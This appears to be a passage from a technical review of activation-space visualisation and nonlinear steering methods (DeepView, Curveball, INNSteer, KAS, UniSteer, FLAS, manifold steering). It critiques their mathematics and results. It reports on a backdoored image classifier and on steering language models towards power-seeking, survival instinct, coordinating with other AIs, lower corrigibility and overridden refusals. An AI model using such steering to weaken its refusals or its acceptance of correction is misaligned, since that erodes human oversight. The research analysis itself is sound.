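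The map also included an adversarial example, a picture of a ship with small changes that made the classifier label it a car. This example sat in a small "car" pocket inside the ship area. Images decoded from in and around the pocket all looked like ships, but the classifier's label switched from ship to car and back.

In another test, they trained a clothing-image classifier with a backdoor, so that a small pattern made it give the wrong label. It still had 90% accuracy on clean images, so the fault was hard to notice. The map put some bags next to the trousers, and images decoded from that area were bags with a pattern in the top right corner, which the classifier labelled as trousers. But 20 of the 600 images on the map contained the pattern, and the inverse blends images it was given, so a map of clean images would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

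### DeepView on a language model

DeepView's original tests mapped positions back to input images. In *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2024) applied DeepView to the activations of BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once and is often used for classification. They took the activation at a marker token that stands for the whole text, and replaced the straight-line distance in the formula with one based on the angle between activations.

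The formula ignores the classifier's outputs when λ = 1. At this setting, predicting the classifier's label from a text's neighbours on the chart gave an error of 27% for the original BERT and 2% for versions trained further on each task. With λ = 0.8, the error for the original BERT also fell to 2%. Roberts and colleagues conclude that the original activations contain the information needed for the task but are not arranged around it, and that further training rearranges them.

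Roberts and colleagues then looked at a version of BERT trained on seven tasks together. On the map, the areas for two of the datasets, RTE and MNLI, overlapped. Both datasets ask whether one statement follows from another, and a table of errors confirmed that a nearest-neighbour classifier mixed up these two most often. They predicted that training on MNLI should help with RTE. To test this, they took a BERT trained only on MNLI, froze it and trained a new output layer for RTE. Its accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.68 for a BERT trained directly on RTE. The table of errors alone would have led to the same prediction, but the experiment confirms that the overlap was real.

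The map also helped them find an adversarial text, a negative film review with a random web address added to the end. They mixed it with 5,000 ordinary reviews and zoomed in on the largest area where the classifier was uncertain. It was the fifth point they opened. This was a single trial, and they knew the set contained an adversarial text.

### Following a network through training

In *DeepVisualInsight*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) made a series of decision maps to show how an image classifier changes during training. After each epoch, they recorded the 512-number activation vectors just before the classifier's final layer. They then fitted an encoder to reduce each vector to two coordinates and a decoder to map coordinates back to vectors. To colour a pixel, they decoded its position and ran the final layer on the result.

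Yang and colleagues wanted the borders to be accurate, so they blended pairs of images from different classes until the classifier could barely choose between them, and included the resulting activations in the fit. The loss has three parts:

- UMAP's loss keeps neighbours together, including activations near a border.
- A reconstruction loss gives more weight to the entries of the activation that most affect the two highest class scores.
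- A continuity loss discourages the encoder and decoder from changing much between epochs, so that the pictures can be compared.

To check the result, Yang and colleagues measured how often the classifier's prediction stayed the same after they projected an activation and decoded it. Their method was about as good as UMAP at preserving predictions and neighbours, but much better at preserving which border points were closest to each activation. It also decoded points far faster, although they report UMAP's time as about 17 seconds in the text and more than 1,800 seconds in a table.

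In one case study, 10% of the training images were given the wrong label. Correctly labelled images moved into the map area for their label within a few epochs. Many mislabelled ones stayed in the area for their true class until late in training, when the classifier moved some of them to the area for their wrong label. *Neural Surveillance* (2024), a paper on watching training live, describes other methods that detect mislabelled examples from how the network learns or forgets them, which is evidence for this difference that doesn't depend on the map.

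Another case study followed adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist adversarial examples. Over three rounds, accuracy on adversarial images rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. The maps showed one way ordinary images can come to be mislabeled. As the classifier learned to label ten adversarial images correctly, an ordinary test image close to them moved into their area and got the wrong label.

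### Measuring length through a map

On a curved surface, the distance between two points depends on whether we measure along the surface or straight through the space around it. A pullback metric measures along the surface by using the derivatives of a map. For a decoder ψ, let J(z) be its d × k matrix of derivatives at z. As *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) defines it, the pullback metric on the reduced space is

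G(z) = J(z)ᵀ J(z)

A small step h in the coordinates has length √(hᵀG(z)h). This equals ‖J(z)h‖, the distance that the decoded activation moves. For a path z(t), with t running from 0 to 1, adding up the steps gives

L = ∫ √(z′(t)ᵀ G(z(t)) z′(t)) dt

*Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) also defines L as the length of a path after decoding, and a geodesic as the path between two points that minimizes L.

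On the quarter circle from the section on autoencoders, the decoder's output moves 1.57 times as fast as the evenly spaced coordinate t. G is therefore 1.57² = 2.47 everywhere, and the geodesic between the ends has length 1.57. With t² as the coordinate, G varies along the curve, but the length is still 1.57 because the decoded curve is the same.

An encoder φ gives a metric on activation space instead. Its matrix of derivatives has k rows and d columns, so

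G(a) = J(a)ᵀ J(a)

is a d × d matrix. It measures how far the reduced coordinates move when the activation moves. Oozeer and colleagues use this version for steering.

At least d − k independent directions have no effect on the coordinates to first order, so moving in them has zero length under the metric. For example, if φ gives the angle of a point around a circle, moving straight outwards from the circle has zero length. Oozeer and colleagues add a small constant to the metric so that every move has positive length. They describe moves off the activation manifold as heavily penalized, but the small eigenvalues they give for those directions make such moves short. Sun and colleagues' extra score corrected this problem on the torus.

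### A test for curvature

Raval and colleagues used a decoder's pullback metric to test whether language model activations have a linear geometry. They had a separate set of activations for each of four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The test had four steps:

1. Train an ensemble of variational autoencoders on the activations.
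2. Average the decoders' pullback metrics.
3. Pick 500 random pairs of activations and encode each pair as z₁ and z₂. Find the geodesic between them by adjusting the points along a path until it is as short as possible.
4. Divide the length of the geodesic by the straight-line distance between the coordinates:

R = L / ‖z₂ − z₁‖

Raval and colleagues plotted R for each concept. Many values were well above 1, and the distributions differed between concepts. They took this as evidence against linear geometry.

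This conclusion doesn't follow, because L is a length in activation space and ‖z₂ − z₁‖ is a length in the reduced space. Suppose the decoder is linear, ψ(z) = μ + Wz, so that its output is perfectly flat. Then G = WᵀW everywhere, the geodesic is a straight line, and

R = ‖W(z₂ − z₁)‖ / ‖z₂ − z₁‖

R can therefore take any value between the smallest and largest singular values of W, which are the smallest and largest factors by which W scales a vector. If W multiplies one coordinate by 5 and halves the other, and the two outputs are perpendicular, R is 5 for some pairs and 0.5 for others. The plot would show a wide spread of values even though the map has no curvature.

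Variational autoencoders make large values of R likely. Their Gaussian prior keeps the standard deviation of each latent coordinate close to 1, but activations can have any standard deviation. If it is 10 along some straight direction, the decoder has to stretch the matching coordinate about tenfold, so R is about 10. The differences in R between concepts could also arise because some sets of activations are more spread out than others.

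R can also miss curvature. If the coordinate on a unit circle is the angle in radians, the decoder doesn't stretch it, and R is 1 for every pair of points on the same side of the seam. Raval and colleagues found that R rose with curvature on artificial spheres, but it also depends on the choice of coordinates.

The averaging in step 2 raises another problem. Raval and colleagues build on *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024), which averages several decoders over one reduced space, but their appendix describes autoencoders trained independently, each with its own encoder. Training leaves the arrangement of the coordinates arbitrary, so the same z could stand for different activations in different autoencoders, and an average of their metrics at z would mean little. Even with a shared space, the 2024 paper reports that geodesics followed the data less closely than hoped,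 possibly because the decoders agreed too much in places without data.

### A better ratio

We can remove the main fault by comparing two lengths in activation space:

C = L / ‖ψ(z₂) − ψ(z₁)‖

C is 1 for a linear decoder, whatever W is, and it can't be less than 1 because no path is shorter than a straight line. Changing the coordinates doesn't change C. For example, between 0° and 45° on the quarter circle, R is 1.57 with the coordinate t and 3.14 with t², but C is 1.03 with both.

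For an ensemble of M decoders that share a reduced space, the matching straight-line distance is

√((1/M) Σₘ ‖ψₘ(z₂) − ψₘ(z₁)‖²)

because averaging the metrics is equivalent to joining the decoders' outputs into one long vector and dividing it by √M. The main text of *Curveball Steering* adds a further term to the metric for changes in the decoder's predicted noise, which its appendix leaves out. That term would have to go, or the straight-line distance would need a matching one, since it can lengthen a path even on a flat sheet.

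C depends on the number of coordinates. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that if the decoder is a one-to-one map onto the whole data space, every geodesic decodes to a straight line. C would then be 1 however curved the data were, so a full-width invertible network can't detect curvature this way. With fewer coordinates, C could exceed 1 even for flat data, either because an overfitted decoder produces a wavy surface or because a poor search for the geodesic returns a path that is too long. Repeating the procedure on random Gaussian points with the same mean and covariance as the activations would be a useful control. A clearly higher C for the real activations would be evidence of curvature.

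### Circles and other curves in language models

The evidence of curvature is better for some concepts. Raval and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that the days of the week form a circle in a language model's activations. If the days are evenly spaced, C is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for days three apart, with an average of 1.19 over all pairs. Even a clear circle therefore gives fairly small values of C, and a test that used only neighbouring days could easily miss the curvature.

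The circle lies in a flat plane, so two PCA coordinates can still describe it perfectly. The finding therefore shows that the weekday activations lie on a curve within that plane, not that we need a nonlinear map to represent them.

Raval and colleagues also cite helices in models that do modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and a curved arrangement of species in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Oozeer and colleagues describe work by Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), who fitted smooth curves through the average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Wurgaft and colleagues chose closed curves for weekdays and months before fitting them, so these curves aren't separate evidence that the activations form loops.

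Oozeer and colleagues note that the activations they studied form clusters rather than a continuous curve. They claim only that a smooth, low-dimensional surface is a useful approximation, not that the model contains a true manifold.

Weekdays, months and numbers also have a natural order that a curve can follow. Power-seeking and corrigibility have no obvious order of this kind, so we can learn little about them from a circle of weekdays.

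## Steering by moving in the reduced coordinates

Steering through a nonlinear map might work better than adding a fixed vector, whether or not concepts like power-seeking lie on a curve. Raval and colleagues tested this with Curveball steering, their method based on kernel PCA. INNSteer, which came three months later, makes a similar edit inside an invertible network. Flow-based methods instead move each activation gradually, guided by a written description of the desired behaviour.

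### Curveball steering step by step

The preparation happens once for each model, layer and concept:

1. Record activations from both classes of examples and subtract their mean.
2. Fit kernel PCA with 20 coordinates to the two classes together.
3. Average the coordinates of each class to get z₀ and z₁, and scale the difference to length 1:

   u = (z₁ − z₀) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖

During generation, Curveball edits the activation a at the last token position before the model chooses the next token:

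1. Map the activation to its coordinates, z = φ(a).
2. Map the coordinates straight back and compute the residual, r = a − ψ(z).
3. Move the coordinates to z + αu, where α is the steering strength.
4. Map the new coordinates to an activation and add the residual:

   a_new = ψ(z + αu) + r

The model then continues from a_new. Substituting the definition of r gives

a_new = a + [ψ(z + αu) − ψ(z)]

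When α is zero, the two terms in the brackets cancel and the activation doesn't change, however badly ψ reconstructs it. Without the residual, steering would replace every activation with its reconstruction even when α is zero.

The second formula also shows that Curveball, like linear steering, adds a vector to the activation, but Curveball's vector depends on the coordinates z. Two activations with the same 20 coordinates receive the same vector, however much they differ otherwise.

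### The residual does not turn with the point

In the circle example from the first section, the activation (1.039, 0.600) lies at an angle of 30° and a distance of 1.2 from the centre. Its residual is (0.173, 0.100). A step of 60° moves the coordinate to 90°, which ψ maps to (0, 1). Adding the residual gives

(0, 1) + (0.173, 0.100) = (0.173, 1.100)

This point is 1.11 from the centre instead of 1.2, and its angle is 81° instead of 90°. The residual still points in the direction that was straight outwards at 30°, which is mostly sideways at 90°. Turning the residual along with the point would have given (0, 1.2), which has the right angle and distance.

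Larger steps increase the error. After half a turn, the old residual points inwards, and the activation ends up 0.8 from the centre. An activation that started at distance 2 would land on the centre, where the angle is undefined.

Raval and colleagues describe the residual as the part of the activation orthogonal to the learned manifold. If the inverse is approximate, the residual also contains ψ's reconstruction error. A residual that is orthogonal at the starting point may not be orthogonal at the end point, and the resulting error depends on the residual's direction. For example, if the manifold is a circle in a flat plane within a 2,048-dimensional space, only the part of the residual within that plane causes the error, because the part perpendicular to the plane stays orthogonal to the circle without being rotated.

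### The test on artificial spheres

To study curvature on its own, Raval and colleagues generated two classes of points as separate patches on a sphere. They placed the sphere in 512 dimensions with a random linear map and added a little noise. The sphere's radius was 10/κ, so raising the curvature κ from 0.1 to 20 shrank the radius from 100 to 0.5. They then steered points towards the other class at strengths from 0 to 20.

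They measured how far each steered point was from the centre of the target class and from the nearest training points. On the first measure, they report that Curveball was competitive with or better than linear steering in 72.9% of the combinations of curvature and strength. When κ was above 10, Curveball's points were about a third as far from the nearest training points as linear steering's. The two methods did about equally well when κ was below 2.

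The second measure favours Curveball because Curveball's inverse for these data was the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, whose weighted averages can't be far from the training points. The test is artificial, so the exact sphere is known, and distance to it would have been a fairer measure.

The design also changes the sphere's size along with its curvature, so a straight step of a given length is 200 times as large relative to the radius at κ = 20 as at κ = 0.1. A step that long would move a point out of any small cloud, even a flat one. The steering strengths aren't equivalent either, because α is a distance in activation space for linear steering and in kernel PCA coordinates for Curveball. Scaling the steps to the size of the sphere, and comparing the methods when they move points equally far, would show how much of the advantage comes from curvature.

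### Results on two language models

Raval and colleagues steered two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at layer 10 and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct at layer 22. They chose these layers because the classes were easy to separate there.

They tested four behaviours with two-option questions, such as whether the model would like access to users' chat histories. The score is the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. For four other traits, the models wrote open-ended responses, and another language model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each response showed the trait. The score for these traits is the average rise in the rating.

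| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

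Curveball did better than linear steering in ten of the 16 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in five. Raval and colleagues call this a consistent improvement in their abstract, which is too strong. Curveball won seven of the eight comparisons on two-option questions but only three of the eight on open-ended traits. On Llama, it raised power-seeking by 47 points, compared with 16 for linear steering, but it raised rudeness by 26.1, compared with 85.7 for linear steering.

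The gains on two-option questions are also hard to interpret. A model that can no longer process the question and answers at random will choose each option half the time. If it almost never chose the power-seeking answer before, random answering alone would raise the probability of that answer by nearly 50 points. Only the 93.4-point rise for corrigibility on Phi is too large to explain this way.

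Two of the open-ended results also look odd, because a rise of 100 is possible only if every response scored 0 before steering and 100 after it. The results don't measure whether steering made the responses worse in other ways. A response could get full marks for rudeness without answering the question, and both methods might have made the models less fluent or less accurate.

### Why might Curveball work?

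Raval and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that Curveball adapts to different parts of the activation space, mostly from layer 10 of Llama.

They first grouped the class-0 activations for corrigibility into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster, using the matching class-1 activations. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the overall vector, which suggests that one direction can't suit every activation.

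However, clustering can produce such differences by itself. Suppose the true shift between the classes is (5, 0) everywhere, but the class-0 activations vary by +1 or −1 in the second coordinate for unrelated reasons. Clustering separates the two groups, and their steering vectors are (5, −1) and (5, 1). Running the same analysis on simulated data with a single fixed shift would show how much of the spread is real.

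The next test examined the direction in which Curveball moves each activation. Raval and colleagues took a very small step ε in the reduced coordinates and computed

ψ(φ(a) + εu) − a

The angles between these displacements and the difference of the class means formed several peaks, which they took as evidence that Curveball changes direction from region to region. But this formula leaves out the residual. It equals

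[ψ(φ(a) + εu) − ψ(φ(a))] − r

As ε shrinks, the bracket approaches zero but r stays the same size, so the test mostly measures reconstruction error. In the circle example, a step of 1° should move the activation by (−0.009, 0.015), along the circle. The formula gives (−0.182, −0.085), which is more than ten times as long and points mostly towards the centre. Even PCA, which steers every activation in the same direction, could produce several peaks in this test. Subtracting ψ(φ(a)) instead of a would remove r.

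Finally, the same step in the reduced coordinates moved some activations further than others. Each class-0 activation has a partner in class 1, so Raval and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the size of each activation's edit and the distance to its partner. A positive correlation means that Curveball moves activations further when their partners are further away. The table shows their correlations alongside the Llama results.

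| Concept | Correlation | Curveball's lead over linear steering on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.54 | 10 |
| Power-seeking | 0.43 | 31 |
| Wealth-seeking | 0.38 | 13 |
| Rudeness | 0.14 | −59.6 |
| Sadness | 0.09 | 4.1 |
| Excitement | 0.06 | −3.5 |
| Humour | −0.002 | −26.7 |
| Corrigibility | −0.42 | −4 |

They suggest using this correlation to decide in advance whether to use Curveball. The three highest correlations belong to concepts where Curveball did better, but the fourth highest belongs to rudeness, where Curveball had its largest loss. With only eight concepts, the pattern may just reflect the difference between the two kinds of test. If the edit sizes also leave out the residual, the correlations have the same fault as the directions.

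### What Curveball has been compared with

Raval and colleagues compared Curveball only with adding the difference of the class means, so it is unclear whether the curved map itself helps. Curveball also restricts the edit to patterns that 20 coordinates can describe, which could remove noise from the steering direction. Running the same algorithm with ordinary PCA and 20 coordinates would test this explanation, because it would keep the restriction without the curvature. Comparisons with an autoencoder or an invertible network would show whether kernel PCA is a good choice of nonlinear map.

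Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, tested Curveball against their own nonlinear method, KAS, which uses a kernel but no reduced coordinates. KAS gives each activation a score, its average similarity to the class-1 activations bⱼ minus its average similarity to the class-0 activations aᵢ:

S(a) = (1/n₁) Σⱼ κ(a, bⱼ) − (1/n₀) Σᵢ κ(a, aᵢ)

KAS then moves the activation a chosen distance in the direction that raises the score fastest. With the linear kernel a · b, this direction is always μ₁ − μ₀, so KAS becomes linear steering. With a Gaussian kernel, nearby class-1 activations pull the activation towards them and nearby class-0 activations push it away. If class 1 forms two clusters, one on each side of class 0, the class means could coincide. Linear steering would then have no direction to move in, but KAS with a Gaussian kernel could still move each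 activation towards the nearer cluster. KAS needs no inverse map because it edits the activation directly in activation space.

Abdullaev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B-it while its instructions discouraged the target behaviour. Each value in the table is the average probability, across 50 test questions, of the answer that matched the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Linear | Curveball | KAS |
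|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7% | 39.5% | 27.5% | 40.2% |
| Corrigibility | 0.05% | 33.8% | 35.1% | 43.5% |
| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 26.0% | 55.0% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% | 58.5% |
| Survival instinct | 43.7% | 43.6% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Sycophancy | 53.2% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 53.7% |

Curveball beat linear steering by less than 2 points on two behaviours and lost by 12 and 18 points on two others. No method had a noticeable effect on the remaining two. Most of the steered probabilities are near or below 50%, so some of the gains could again come from answers becoming more random. In a separate test of overriding refusals, Curveball had almost no effect at the strengths that kept the models fluent.

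For the refusal test, Abdullaev and colleagues fitted Curveball to only 256 activations. They acknowledge that this may have put it at a disadvantage, since Raval and colleagues used 1,500 to 2,000. Abdullaev and colleagues were also comparing Curveball with their own method. Still, their results give little reason to expect Curveball's advantage to carry over to larger models. KAS's results suggest that nonlinear steering can help without dimensionality reduction.

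### INNSteer

Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, shift activations inside an invertible network. Their method, INNSteer, trains a small network F that maps an activation to a new space of the same dimension, where a straight shift should control the behaviour better. It adds the shift there and applies the exact inverse:

a_new = F⁻¹(F(a) + αu)

Esser and colleagues made the same kind of edit on image networks in 2020. F keeps every dimension, so the formula has no residual and the edit involves no dimensionality reduction.

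The circle shows the advantage. Let F return a point's angle and its distance from the centre. The activation (1.039, 0.600) becomes (30°, 1.2). Adding 60° to the angle gives (90°, 1.2), and the inverse returns (0, 1.2). The distance is unchanged, whereas Curveball's fixed residual reduced it to 1.11. (This F fails at the centre and has a seam, so it works only on part of the plane.)

With INNSteer, two steps of strength α also have the same effect as one step of strength 2α, and a step of −α undoes a step of α, apart from rounding. Neither is true of Curveball, because it recomputes the residual each time. Steering the example forwards by 60° and then back by 60° with Curveball gives (0.951, 0.471) instead of the starting point, (1.039, 0.600).

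For small α, INNSteer moves the activation by approximately

α J(a)⁻¹ u

where J(a) is the matrix of derivatives of F at a. The direction and size of the edit therefore depend on the whole activation, not just on 20 coordinates. The inverse matrix also brings a risk, because it magnifies the shift in any direction that F shrinks, just as Glow's inverse magnified rounding errors.

An exact inverse doesn't guarantee that the edited activation is realistic, either. Suppose class 0 lies near (0, 0) and class 1 near (2, 4), and consider two invertible maps:

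F₁(p, q) = (p, q)

F₂(p, q) = (p, q − p²)

The first output coordinate separates the classes equally well under both maps, but shifting it by 2 moves (0, 0) to (2, 0) under F₁ and to (2, 4) under F₂. Only the edit under F₂ reaches class 1. Training a network only to separate the classes would not favour F₂, so the training objective must also depend on where real activations lie, for example through a likelihood loss, as in normalising flows.

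Nguyen and Le report that INNSteer controlled behaviour better than linear and other nonlinear methods, including ones that transport one distribution of activations to another. They tested it on language models of several families and sizes, and found that the text stayed mostly fluent. If other groups confirm these results, they would suggest that an exact inverse helps steering more than a small number of coordinates does. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent comparison so far, covers 23 methods but not INNSteer or Curveball.

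### UniSteer

Curveball needs a separate fit and a separate direction for every concept. *UniSteer* (2026) trains one continuous flow for each language model and tells it what to do in words. The flow learns to turn random noise into activations that match a description, such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation, it takes three steps:

1. Choose an edit strength λ between 0 and 1.
2. Run the flow backwards from time 1 to time 1 − λ, using a description of the current behaviour.
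3. Run it forwards to time 1 again, using a description of the wanted behaviour.

At λ = 0 the activation doesn't change. At λ = 1 the flow takes it all the way back to noise and rebuilds it under the new description. The partly noisy state keeps all d dimensions, so this isn't dimensionality reduction either.

We can work out the edit exactly in a simple case. Suppose each activation is a single number, and the activations for the two descriptions follow Gaussian distributions with means m₀ and m₁ and standard deviation 1. With τ = 1 − λ, a perfectly trained flow gives

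a_new = a + (m₁ − m₀) (1 − τ / √((1 − τ)² + τ²))

If the means are 0 and 4, an activation at 1 moves to 2.17 when λ = 0.5 and to 5 when λ = 1. In both cases the flow adds an amount that doesn't depend on the activation a, so this is linear steering. The same holds in higher dimensions when the two Gaussians have the same covariance. The flow can improve on a fixed vector only if the activations for the two descriptions differ in shape as well as position.

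*UniSteer* drew its training data from about 270,000 examples and tested flows on three language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On all three, steering with the flows brought out the target trait most strongly, whether the trait was evil, sycophancy or hallucination. The rival methods included linear steering and learned edits, which were fitted separately to each trait. However, the average trait score counted only responses above a minimum coherence score, so a method that often produced nonsense could still score well.

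The same flow also serves as a classifier. It runs an activation partway back and forward again under each candidate label, and picks the label with the smallest reconstruction error. This works only because the flow is computed in finite steps. An exact flow would reconstruct every activation with zero error under every label.

### FLAS

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) presents FLAS, which also uses a flow guided by a written description but never runs it backwards. It starts from the current activation and takes N steps:

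a_next = a + (T/N) v(a, t, c)

Here v is a neural network that gives the velocity, t is the time, c is the description, and the total time T sets the strength. Training runs the rest of the language model on the edited activation and adjusts v until the model is likely to produce text that shows the concept. It doesn't use pairs of noise and data. FLAS therefore needs neither an inverse map nor a set of coordinates.

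The main test used AxBench, which combines ratings for showing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently into a score from 0 to 2. On concepts absent from training, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B-it, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.762. On the larger Gemma-2-9B-it, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091.

Taking several steps helped on the smaller model, where the score rose from 0.837 with one step to 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, though ten steps gave only 1.020. *Beyond Steering Vector* cites this result and the curved paths the activations follow as evidence that effective steering has to be nonlinear. But the next layer receives only the end point, so the shape of the path doesn't matter in itself. The extra steps may help simply because they let the same network make a more complicated edit.

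Yang and colleagues found a less favourable result when they measured more side effects, including knowledge, mathematical reasoning, bias and truthfulness. None of the activation steering methods they tested, including FLAS, made the concept show more strongly than prompting did without causing more side effects overall. On Gemma-2-2B-it, FLAS raised the concept rating by 1.06 points out of 2, slightly more than prompting's 0.96. But it lowered the rating for answering the question by 0.67, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

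FLAS also transferred poorly to other languages. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, its gain in the concept rating fell to 0.47, while the gain from prompting rose to 1.03. FLAS kept only 43% of the overall improvement it had achieved in English, the lowest share of the 13 methods in that comparison.

Some of the disagreement may come from the training data. Yang and colleagues trained on 500 concepts, whereas the main FLAS results used about 16,000. In the scaling test in *Beyond Steering Vector*, FLAS was still behind prompting when trained on 1,900 concepts but had overtaken it by 5,500.

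## Steering along fitted curves and learned distances

Curveball and INNSteer compute a direction from two classes of examples. For concepts with an order, such as weekdays or ages, a researcher can instead fit a curve through the activations and steer along it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tried this method, which they called manifold steering, on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

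### A spline as the inverse map

They asked the kind of addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages that Oozeer and colleagues later used for their autoencoders, and took activations from the same place (layer 28, last token). Fitting the curve takes four steps:

1. Reduce the activations to 64 coordinates with PCA.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer. This gives one centroid per answer, so seven for weekdays and 91 for ages.
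3. Give each centroid a position u. For letters and ages, u is the answer's place in the order. For weekdays and months, it is the centroid's angle in the plane of the first two principal components.
4. Fit a cubic spline s(u) through the centroids. A cubic spline joins neighbouring points with cubic polynomials whose slopes and curvatures match where the pieces meet. For weekdays and months, the spline closes into a loop.

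The spline is the inverse map ψ, from one coordinate u to a point in the 64-dimensional PCA space. Inverting it gives the forward map, which takes a point on the curve back to its u. The forward map is undefined off the curve, where almost every real activation lies. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this problem by steering between centroids, whose coordinates they already know.

To steer from u₀ to u₁, they move u evenly between the two. At each position they edit the activation a of some prompt:

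a_new = a + W(s(u) − Wᵀ(a − μ))

Here W and μ are the PCA directions and mean, as in the first section. The edit replaces all 64 PCA coordinates with those of the point on the curve and keeps the rest of a, whereas Curveball shifts an activation from its original position. Replacing the coordinates may do little harm at the last token of a question about weekdays, but in open-ended text they could also encode the topic or tone, and the edit would erase that information.

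If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight-line edit from Monday to Thursday is 0.81 from the nearest day, while a spline through the seven points stays close to the circle throughout.

### Distances along two curves

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second spline of the same kind to the model's outputs. They first averaged the answer probabilities for each correct answer and took square roots, so that Euclidean distance matches Hellinger distance. They then measured how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve.

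| Task | Questions | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight through activation space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry, apart from scale. The figures for letters and ages are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Both splines pass through the answers in the same order, so a distance along either one is a sum of steps between neighbours. Over many steps, both sums grow roughly in proportion to the number of answers passed, so they correlate strongly even if the individual steps don't match. Curves fitted through the letters in a shuffled order, the same in both spaces, would probably correlate nearly as strongly. Correlating the lengths of the individual steps would be a stricter test.

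The last column also compares a straight distance in one space with a curved distance in the other. Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so if the outputs for 20, 50 and 80 barely overlap, the straight distances between them are all about equal. The 0.36 for ages shows that the activations don't lie along a straight line, but not that straight distances between activations fail to match those between outputs.

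### Naturalness energy

In a more direct test, Wurgaft and colleagues steered between up to 50 pairs of answers per task. For each pair, they took 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line between the two centroids, and inserted each point into 16 random prompts from the same task. Along the curve, the probability moved in order from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the middle the unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

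To put a number on this, they measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. The Bhattacharyya distance between two lists of probabilities is

d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

It is 0 for identical lists and infinite for lists with no overlap. Between "certainly Monday" and "Monday or Tuesday with equal probability", it is −log √0.5, or about 0.35. The naturalness energy of a path is the distance from each output pₜ to the nearest point on the output curve, added up over the 50 points:

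E = Σₜ min_q d(pₜ, q)

| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve's energy is lower than the straight line's by a factor of 2.8 on average, but the practical size of the gap varies a lot. Dividing the energy by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap with natural outputs. For weekdays, the overlap is 99% along the curve and 98% along the straight line, compared with 90% and 76% for ages.

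A path can have low energy even when steering fails. If the output stayed "Monday" along the whole path, the energy would be near zero, so the energy is only useful alongside evidence that the answer changed.

The two methods also differ in how much of the activation they replace. Manifold steering replaced the 64 PCA coordinates and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while linear steering replaced all 4,096 numbers. Some of the gap could come from this difference rather than from the shape of the path. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 coordinates would separate the two explanations.

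### Working back from outputs to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing 20 outputs along the output curve and searching for a path of activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line in the first 32 PCA coordinates and adjusted ten control points until the model's outputs came close to the targets. This is similar to the pre-image searches for kernel PCA, with the model's outputs in place of the reduced coordinates.

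They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve. The R² was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, compared with 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23 for a straight line. For ages it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line. The search did not use the activation curve, so this is better evidence of a link than the correlations. However, the R² measures fit only in the directions in which the activation curve varies, so a path could move far in other directions without lowering its score.

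In the experiments on months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues added a penalty that kept the lengths of the activations close to normal, to stop the search from drifting towards a shortcut through unusually long ones. If such shortcuts exist, an unnatural activation can produce a natural output, so a low energy doesn't guarantee that the activations are natural.

### Surfaces with two coordinates, and a video model

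The same method works with more than one coordinate. In one task, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring squares, from which it learned which words could come next. The researchers fitted a surface to the model's activations with thin-plate splines, the two-dimensional counterpart of cubic splines, using each word's row and column as its coordinates. Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the model's predictions across the grid in that direction and hardly changed their position in the other. Steering along straight lines again made the predictions jump.

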